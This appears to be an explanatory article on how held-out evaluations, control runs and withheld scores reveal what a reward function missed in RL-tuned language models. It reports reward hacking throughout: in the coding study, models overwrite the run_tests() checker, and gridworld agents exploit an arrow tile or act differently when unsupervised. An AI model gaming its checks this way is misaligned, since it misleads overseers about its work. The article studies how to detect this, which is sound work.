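# Held-out evaluations for finding what a reward function missed in RL-tuned language models

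## What a reward function does and does not measure

Held-out evaluations are tests that developers keep out of a model's training. They are important for language models tuned by reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that score what a model does and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One number rarely captures everything developers want, so a tuned model can earn a higher score without becoming more useful, or while getting worse in ways the score doesn't measure. The training curve looks the same in either case. Knowing what the score covers helps developers decide which tests to hold out.

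### The tuning loop

Tuning starts from a model that can already continue text. For each prompt x the model gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and researchers call this distribution the policy, π. A training program draws a prompt from a collection, samples one or more responses from the policy and hands them to a scorer, which returns a number r(x, y) for each. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with high scores become more likely and responses with low scores less likely. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and counts a score as high or low relative to the rest of the group. Over many rounds the loop pushes up the expected reward:

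J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π(· | x)

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forms the scorer can take. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. It then scores everything the policy produces. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by running code against unit tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

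Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the tuned model π moves too far from the starting model π₀. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which for one prompt x is Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. A coefficient β sets how much is subtracted for each nat.

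The reward r is a proxy reward, whether a network or a program computes it. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the developers want, whether or not anyone can score it. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a tuned model, the result is proxy-learning, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended objective. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the model exploits a flaw in how the scorer works.

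### When raising a proxy is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if the set of possible policies contains some π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. The proxy is unhackable if the set contains no such pair.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot always makes the same choice about each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans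 the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Language models are stochastic policies because they sample their responses, and no real reward model or test suite will rank every policy correctly.

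The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would pass through. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which fixes a base policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. For a language model, the obvious base policy is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from which RL starts, so applying the definition requires measuring that checkpoint too.

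### Three kinds of unmeasured axis

An unmeasured axis is a property of the model's behaviour that the proxy reward does not register. Writing the expectation out as a sum shows where such properties can sit. If D(x) is the share of training prompts that are x, then

J(π) = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

If a prompt never occurs in training, its probability D(x) is zero, so the model's response to it does not affect the objective J. Tuning can still change that response a great deal, because the same parameters produce every response. For example, a model tuned only on mathematics problems may answer medical questions differently afterwards.

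A reward function can also miss properties of the responses it scored. If r(x, y) = r(x, y′), the reward does not reflect any difference between y and y′. For example, when the correct answer is 42, a checker that compares final answers gives full marks to both "42, and I am certain" and "42, though this is close to a guess". Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can likewise receive the same score.

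The remaining properties can only be seen across several responses. One is variety, which is whether a model that can solve a problem in two ways ever uses both. Another is consistency, which is whether the model gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. J measures neither, because each term in the sum scores one response to one prompt without comparing it to any other.

This makes variety harder to repair than stated confidence. If a checker ignores confidence, a developer can in principle write a new r(x, y) that takes it into account. No function of one prompt and one response can do the same for variety, because J is linear in the policy's distribution for each prompt. Suppose a correct answer A and a correct answer B both earn reward 1. A policy that gives each of them half the time scores

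0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

and a policy that always gives A scores

1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

No choice of rewards makes a varied policy the only optimum. If one of two responses earns slightly more than the other, always giving that response is the unique best policy. A mixture of responses is optimal only when every response in it earns the maximum reward, and then always giving any one of them is optimal too.

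When models answer some training prompts incorrectly, they can have the same expected reward but differ in how well their answers agree across wordings of a question. Suppose training contains two questions, each in two wordings, and all four prompts are equally common. A model that gets both wordings of one question right and both wordings of the other wrong has an expected reward of 0.5. A model that gets exactly one wording of each question right has the same expected reward, even though rephrasing always changes whether its answer is correct. If every wording is in training and the model answers all of them correctly, its answers also agree across wordings.

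Linearity shows only that the reward permits a loss of variety. Whether training causes one depends on the updates. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) showed that when a simple policy follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, its reward minus the current average. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers share the other 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, yet the log ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04 because A was already more probable.

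Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, which is slightly stronger than their equation supports. Once wrong answers have no probability left, two equally good answers both have zero advantage and the ratio of their probabilities stops changing, so further drift requires either some lower-scoring answers or sampling noise. Real training usually has both. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for the noisy case that, given several equally good answers and one bad one, a small enough step size and no KL penalty, GRPO ends up on a single good answer with probability 1. One way to avoid collapse is to make the reward depend on the policy. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often that outcome appears in the sampled group, so the reward no longer depends on one response alone.

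### What a KL penalty changes

The argument about ties assumes plain expected reward. With a KL penalty the objective becomes J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), which is no longer linear and has a single optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

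π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the KL-regularized optimum, two responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, because their exponential factors cancel. If that model split its correct answers 90/10, the optimum does too, whatever the KL penalty weight β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not raise the rarer answer's share. They also point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

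The penalty does have some connection to variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts: an entropy bonus, which favours spread, and a pull towards responses that the starting model already found likely. Their sum is highest when the tuned model matches the starting model, not when it spreads probability evenly across responses. The penalty therefore limits drift, and preserves variety to the extent that the starting model had it.

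Experiments in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) fit this, but they also show that a penalty strong enough to hold the policy near its starting point can keep it from learning the task. On a task called PantryPlan, a small Qwen model's diversity score rose from 0.91 to 0.931 with the penalty weight β at 0.3, and at least one of eight sampled answers was correct 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the same β brought that success rate down to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses solutions found earlier in training.

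### A case where the intended objective is visible

Developers use a proxy reward because, outside toy settings, nobody can write the intended objective as a function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid environments simple enough for the designers to do so. The agent receives a reward, and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

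In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so stepping on and off one arrow earns as much as sailing laps. The hidden function counts progress round the track. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half the episodes. The hidden function deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

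Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these grids into text. Their prompts gave the model the current grid, its own symbol and the four possible moves, and said nothing about goals or rewards. They then tuned four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO on the visible reward. The results for the larger two:

| Environment and model | Before RL: visible / hidden | After RL: visible / hidden |
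|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.0 / −56.0 | about +25 / +10 (two of three seeds) |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 / −62.5 | about +40 / +25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.2 / −23.1 | about +22 / 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.2 / −28.7 | about +22 / 0 |

The hidden score rose above the baseline in every row of Çağatan and Zhao's results, although they write that RL fails to improve hidden performance. For the 14B model in Absent Supervisor, it rose by more than 80 points, largely because a model that had been wandering learned to reach the goal. RL also opened a gap between the reward and the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor the gap is about 15 points, which matches a model that takes the short route every time and a reward that omits the 30-point penalty in half the episodes.

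Boat Race illustrates this more clearly, because its visible reward barely differs between proper laps and an exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on these grids, sailed proper laps and earned 24.07 visible points and 48.42 hidden points. The tuned models shuttled back and forth on one arrow, earning about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this outcome to exploration, since the models found the shuttling strategy immediately and never sampled a lap. Neither finer-grained credit for individual steps nor prompts that encouraged exploration fixed the failures in Absent Supervisor. A mild entropy bonus did not remove the exploits in either environment.

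The evidence is limited because the 14B runs in these two environments stopped before they converged. Some of the shortfall may also come from models not knowing the aim. Telling an untuned Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9.06 to 21.96. A good hidden score can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden function because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

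### Holding a test out

Language-model developers have no performance function, so they rely on partial substitutes such as held-out evaluations. A held-out evaluation is a test that developers use neither as a training signal nor to choose between training runs. The second condition matters because picking the best of twenty checkpoints by their results on a test is a mild form of training on it.

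Different gaps in a reward function need different tests. For prompts outside the training collection, developers can run a fixed set of evaluations on different axes, in the same way, on checkpoints from before and after RL. For properties of a response that the reward doesn't measure, they can score the same outputs again with something not used in training, such as a hidden test suite, and check whether that score falls while the proxy reward still rises. Stated confidence needs a test of calibration, which is how closely the confidence a model gives matches how often it is right. Calibration is measured over many answers, but some scoring rules grade confidence one answer at a time, so a reward could include it. Developers can measure variety only by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, and consistency across wordings only by asking the same question in several ways.

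## How to build a before-and-after comparison

A single score on a held-out test means little by itself, so developers run the same fixed set of evaluations, called a panel, on checkpoints from before and after RL. The comparison can show that a model got worse at something while its reward rose. Because RL changes a model in several ways at once, developers also need control runs to tell whether the reward caused the decline.

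### Building the panel

Suppose developers tune a model to write code, with a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. They could build a panel as follows.

1. List what the reward registers. Here it is only whether the code passes those tests.
2. List what the intended objective also requires. Users want code that works on inputs the tests don't cover, that leaves the tests alone, and that comes with an honest description. They also want the model to keep its other abilities, such as answering questions about history.
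3. Choose a test for each difference between the lists. A hidden test suite can cover the extra inputs, a search for code that redefines the test functions can cover tampering, and an ordinary question-answering benchmark can cover history.
4. Freeze the prompts, the sampling settings and the graders. If a grader is itself a language model, this includes its version and its instructions.
5. Run the panel on the base model, the supervised checkpoint (the model after it has learned to imitate example answers, but before RL), several RL checkpoints and the final model.

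The list of requirements is worth writing before training starts, because it commits the developers to a prediction. A drop on an axis they named in advance is much better evidence than one they found by looking through twenty axes afterwards. The list will never be complete, though, and a panel can't detect a loss on an axis nobody thought of.

To see what RL changed, developers should compare the final model with the supervised checkpoint. If they compare it only with the base model, they will blame RL for the effects of supervised tuning. The intermediate checkpoints show when the score on an axis changed, and a drop that starts just as the reward jumps is more suspicious than a slow decline from the first step. Developers shouldn't use the panel to choose among these checkpoints, because it would then no longer be held out.

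### Why the settings have to stay fixed

Small changes in how developers run a test can move its score as much as training does. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was between 5 and 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small benchmarks such as AIME'24, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

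Other settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8. Even running the same model on five different computing clusters moved one AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 10 runs. They re-evaluated models that other groups had tuned with RL from a distilled model and found little or no statistically significant gain.

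The recommendation to give each model the temperature that suits it best shows what each checkpoint can do at its best, while freezing one shared temperature shows how behaviour changes for a user who leaves the settings alone. Developers can measure both, despite the apparent conflict, by fixing a short list of temperatures in advance and running every checkpoint at all of them.

### What else RL changes

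If a score falls after RL, the reward is only one possible cause. The training prompts are another, since a model tuned only on programming problems may get worse at history whatever the reward is.

Answer format can also have large effects. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised that score to 64.4% without any training, but cut the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. A companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement for the mathematics model from a prompt containing irrelevant text. An RL run that only taught a model to open its answers differently could therefore look like a large gain or loss in ability.

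Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in the baseline in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Developers often wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, but Qwen base models do much worse with the template than without it. Much of the mathematics model's apparent improvement from RL only brought it back to the score it could already reach without a template. The remedy is to run the starting checkpoint in several formats, including the one in which it scores highest.

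Evaluations cap the number of tokens in a response. If RL makes responses longer, more of them hit the cap before reaching an answer, and the grader marks them wrong. Developers can check for this by counting the truncated responses and rerunning those items with a higher cap.

A before-and-after comparison can be misleading even when you sample both models at the same temperature. RL often concentrates probability on fewer responses, so at a temperature of 0.8 a model may give fairly random answers before training and nearly identical ones afterwards. If the score drops at one temperature but not at another, the model probably still has the ability being tested.

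### Supervised tuning and repaired rewards as controls

Rerunning the panel in other formats and at other temperatures controls for format, length and sampling. It can't separate the effects of the reward from those of the training prompts, because both shaped the same model. To separate them, developers need to train a second model from the same starting checkpoint.

One control is supervised tuning on the same prompts, where the model learns to imitate written answers and receives no reward. If this model loses as much on the history benchmark as the RL model did, the prompts are a more likely cause than the reward. If developers keep only the answers that scored well on the proxy reward, they will pass the proxy's flaws on to the control.

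Supervised tuning also differs from RL in more than the reward. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that supervised models held up better than RL-tuned ones on newer mathematics benchmarks, so a gap between the two runs could come from the training method rather than the reward.

A closer control is an RL run with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but with the flaw in the reward repaired. *Steering RL Training*, a study of reward hacking in the small model Qwen3-4B, used this control with programming problems. The function run_tests() checked each solution, and a loophole let the model's own code overwrite that function. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses.

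The researchers trained three models with the loophole and three without it, then tested all six on problems where the loophole was open. The models trained with the loophole hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they gave a correct solution but overwrote the checker anyway. The models trained without it hacked about 0% of the time. The researchers also varied the name of the checking function during evaluation, to rule out the possibility that the models had memorised one name.

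This attribution is unusually clear because the control models trained on the same problems, so the training prompts can't explain the hacking. The method's weakness is that developers can only repair a flaw they already know about. If the repaired reward has a second flaw nobody has noticed, both runs will learn to exploit it and the comparison will miss it.

### RL with random reward

A developer can use a random reward without knowing what the flaw is. The developer keeps the prompts and the algorithm the same, but gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reward carries no information about which responses are good, so any change in the model must come from the rest of the training procedure.

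One would expect nothing much to change. With coin-toss rewards, a response is as likely to come out above its group's average as below it. Shao and colleagues found something quite different. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same set of mathematics problems under five rewards:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
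| Majority vote | The untuned model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untuned model commonly gave | +24.1 |
| Random | Chance, half of the time | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain shown in the first row. A developer who saw only that row would have overestimated how much mathematics the model learned from the reward used there.

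Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses before RL, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random reward raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without the word "python", that reward stopped helping. The reward for incorrect answers still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't explain all of the improvement.

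The gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than ground truth changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and ground truth did clearly better.

Other researchers have disputed why a random reward helps. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its old value. Once a token has risen past the limit, good rewards no longer push it up, but bad rewards still push it down. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops good rewards from pushing it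 up. For a token at 0.5, the limit is 0.6, which it can reach. Over many updates, clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

Wu and colleagues argue that the model's likely outputs were often memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, the figure for both was zero. They then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. These results are good evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated for Qwen, but weaker evidence that contamination explains the whole effect, because the new problems changed the type of task and the training data as well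 as removing the contamination.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorisation to particular layers of the network. It counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the changes in performance under random rewards to the algorithm. When they trained the same Qwen model on random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the gradient of expected reward more closely than GRPO does. Under GRPO, it rose considerably on one random seed and fell on another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the choice that was more likely at the start.

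Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model often improved with clipping switched off and sometimes declined with it on. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is limited evidence because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part points a different way each time and tends to cancel out, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps. The runs without clipping are better evidence, although Shao and colleagues found that performance in such runs rose or fell by chance.

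Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation, reporting that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when training became unstable at around step 150. This result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because they also write that both the Llama base model and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500.

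One proposed explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, an accurate reward gives them a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G before scaling. With 12 correct responses out of 16, that is 3. The expected loss from switching to random rewards is the same amount, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula can explain why training is smoother for strong models, but not why their scores go up.

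The cause is unsettled, but the control is still useful. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls. The replies suggest running several seeds, since a single random-reward run can raise or lower scores, and including a test newer than the model's training data.

### Subtracting the control

Once there is a control run, developers can subtract its change from the change in the run under test. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. If T is the panel score in the run under test, C is the score in the control, and 0 and 1 mark before and after, it is

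DiD = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Suppose a score falls from 70% to 66% after training on the proxy reward, but only from 70% to 69% after training on a repaired reward. The difference-in-differences is −4 − (−1) = −3 points, so the flaw may explain 3 points of the drop. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 29.1 points with the ground-truth reward and 21.4 with a random reward, so only 7.7 points depended on the reward being informative.

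When both runs start from the same checkpoint, T₀ and C₀ are equal and the formula reduces to T₁ − C₁. Without the "before" score, though, a gap of 3 points could mean either that the proxy reward made the model worse or that the repaired reward made it better.

The subtraction assumes that the changes in the control would also have happened in the run under test, with the effect of the reward added on top. That isn't always true. The share of responses containing code went up and stayed up with random reward, but with ground-truth reward it went up and then came down as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The 7.7 points therefore describe how the two outcomes differed, but they don't measure how much mathematics the model learned.

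### Testing whether a drop is real

Suppose accuracy on a 500-item test in the panel falls from 70% to 66% after RL, which is a drop from 350 correct answers to 330. Suppose also that the model now misses 50 items it used to get right and gets 30 right that it used to miss.

Because both checkpoints answered the same items, the comparison should be made item by item. Score each item −1 if the model lost it, +1 if the model gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average is (30 − 50)/500 = −0.04, or −4 points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that average, is

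√[((50 + 30)/500 − 0.04²) / 500] ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. Dividing the drop by its standard error gives z ≈ −2.25. If nothing had really changed, a value at least that far from zero would turn up about 2.5% of the time, so the drop passes the usual 5% test.

A developer who kept only the two percentages would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be

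√[(0.70 × 0.30)/500 + (0.66 × 0.34)/500] ≈ 0.029

or about 2.9 points, with z ≈ −1.4, which fails the test. The paired method is more sensitive because the 420 items whose result didn't change tell us that most of the difficulty of the test was the same both times. This is a good reason to save the result for every item. The same method works for the difference-in-differences if both runs started from one checkpoint, with the control's final answers in place of the "before" answers.

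Some of the 80 changed items will have changed only because the model samples its answers. Running the starting checkpoint twice shows how many flip without training. Averaging several responses per item reduces this noise. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the item differences divided by √500.

Neither step covers variation between training runs. A paired test on two models can show that those two models differ, but not that training again with another seed would give the same result. *Steering RL Training* averaged 30 responses for each problem, 10 from each of three training seeds, and ran a paired t-test at the 1% level. That is better than using one seed, but a test across problems still treats the three runs as fixed. Treating them as fixed hardly matters when the rates are 79% and 0%, but it could easily change the result when they differ by 4 points.

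### More axes or more items

If RL changed nothing, testing each axis in a panel of 20 at the 5% level would still produce 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm on average. If the axes were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 axes, the threshold for each test is 0.25%, which requires a z beyond about ±3.02. The 4-point drop has a z of −2.25, which falls well short. If the proportions of items lost and gained stayed the same, a drop of this size would pass with about 900 items.

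Developers with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between breadth and precision. Suppose they can afford 10,000 responses per checkpoint, and 16% of items change between checkpoints, as in the example:

| Panel | z needed | Smallest drop that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 axes, 2,000 items each | 2.58 | 2.3 points |
| 20 axes, 500 items each | 3.02 | 5.4 points |
| 100 axes, 100 items each | 3.48 | 13.2 points |

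These figures are optimistic, because a true drop of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time. A panel with 100 axes will detect a collapse almost anywhere but miss most moderate losses, while a panel with 5 axes will detect moderate losses if they occur on the axes the developers chose.

A reasonable compromise is to give most items to the few axes where the lists predict a loss and screen the rest with small tests. If the screen flags an axis, the developers can test it again with new items. Because that second test concerns a single axis chosen in advance, it can use the ordinary 5% level. In the example, the 4-point drop is a good reason to write another thousand items before announcing that the model got worse.

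### Telling proxy-learning from forgetting

Proxy-learning is the likelier explanation when the reward rises, a related unmeasured axis falls, and the control stays flat. The coding model, for example, would pass more of the training tests and fewer of the hidden ones, while a model trained with a repaired reward would do no worse on the hidden tests than before. The relation between the reward and the axis matters because it provides a known way for the reward to cause the loss. In this case, overwriting the checker raises the training-test score without improving the hidden-test score.

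In ordinary forgetting, a model loses abilities its training no longer exercises. The loss usually shows up on axes with no clear connection to the reward, such as the history benchmark, and it also shows up in the controls. If supervised tuning on the same prompts lowers the history score as much as RL did, there is little reason to attribute the drop to the reward.

A random-reward control can make forgetting look like proxy-learning. When the control's updates mostly cancel, it stays close to the starting model and forgets little, while the run under test changes much more. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing checkpoints at a similar KL divergence from the starting model instead of at the same training step. A repaired reward is usually a better control here because it also changes the model in a consistent direction.

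If a score also falls in the control run, the reward may still be at fault, because a repaired reward can contain another flaw. A fall on an axis far from the training task isn't always caused by forgetting, either. *Steering RL Training* cites earlier work in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment, so a model that learns to cheat on its unit tests might also become less honest in conversation. If honesty falls in the run with the loophole but holds steady in the repaired run, the flaw in the reward is a better explanation than forgetting, even though the reward never scored conversations.

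## Comparing the reward with a score withheld from training

Panels mostly test for side effects on prompts outside training. To look for proxy-learning in the training task itself, developers can compare the proxy reward with a withheld score, a second score given to the same outputs but never used in training.

The choice of withheld score depends on the reward. Developers who train on a reward model can collect fresh human ratings or use a larger reward model. Those who train on unit tests can write a hidden test suite or run the same tests in a program that is harder to exploit.

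### Optimising against a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have taken a very large number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. For 100,000 pairs of responses, they recorded which response the gold model scored higher. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

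They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy using RL and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Both methods raised the gold score at first but then led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

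The design makes the fall easy to measure, but it also makes the problem simpler than in real RLHF. Human raters often disagree, whereas the gold model's scores are consistent. Raters can also prefer responses that the developers don't want, an error that can't occur in this design because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. For best-of-n, this follows directly from n:

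KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gold score, counted from zero at the start of optimisation, then the curves that fit their results were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for RL

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

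For best-of-n, the derivative of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. For large n the divergence is close to log n − 1, so it reaches 4 nats when log n ≈ 5, or n ≈ 148. Choosing from more than about 148 responses would lower the average gold score of the chosen response.

With these coefficients, the gold score would be 0.98 at n = 50, 0.95 at n = 1,000, and 0.66 at n = 60,000. The curve is so flat near its peak that a developer with noisy human ratings would struggle to locate the peak, but missing it by a little would barely lower the gold score.

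For RL the derivative is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is βd. The position of this peak is very sensitive to the ratio of the coefficients. If α/β is 2, the peak comes at e², or about 7.4 nats. If α/β is 3, it comes at e⁴, or about 55 nats. A developer who estimated the ratio from early checkpoints could easily predict a peak far from the real one, which is a good reason to keep measuring the withheld score during training.

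Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is a stricter test than fitting the data used to choose the formula. The RL formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fit worse.

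KL divergence isn't a good way to compare RL with best-of-n. RL moved the policy much further for the same gain, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect was like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

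### Why a gap is weaker evidence than a fall

A model can score higher on the proxy than on the withheld score without any overoptimisation. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means picking responses with lucky noise. The expected gold score of a response whose proxy score is x is

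x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 1. More optimisation widens the gap between the two scores, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't explain their results, because their gold scores fell.

Developers should expect the gap between the reward and the withheld score to widen whenever the reward is an imperfect proxy. A fall in the withheld score is stronger evidence that the reward missed something, because it means optimisation has led to responses that the reward systematically overrates.

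The gap also depends on how the scores are scaled. The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them before comparing. Pass rates on two test suites already share a scale, but one suite may be harder than the other. For both kinds of reward, it is safest to compare changes from the starting checkpoint.

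If developers stop training where the withheld score peaks, that score will slightly overstate the checkpoint's quality, because picking the highest score tends to favor checkpoints that scored too high by chance. They need new ratings or a second withheld test suite to estimate how good the chosen checkpoint is.

### Preference data and the KL budget

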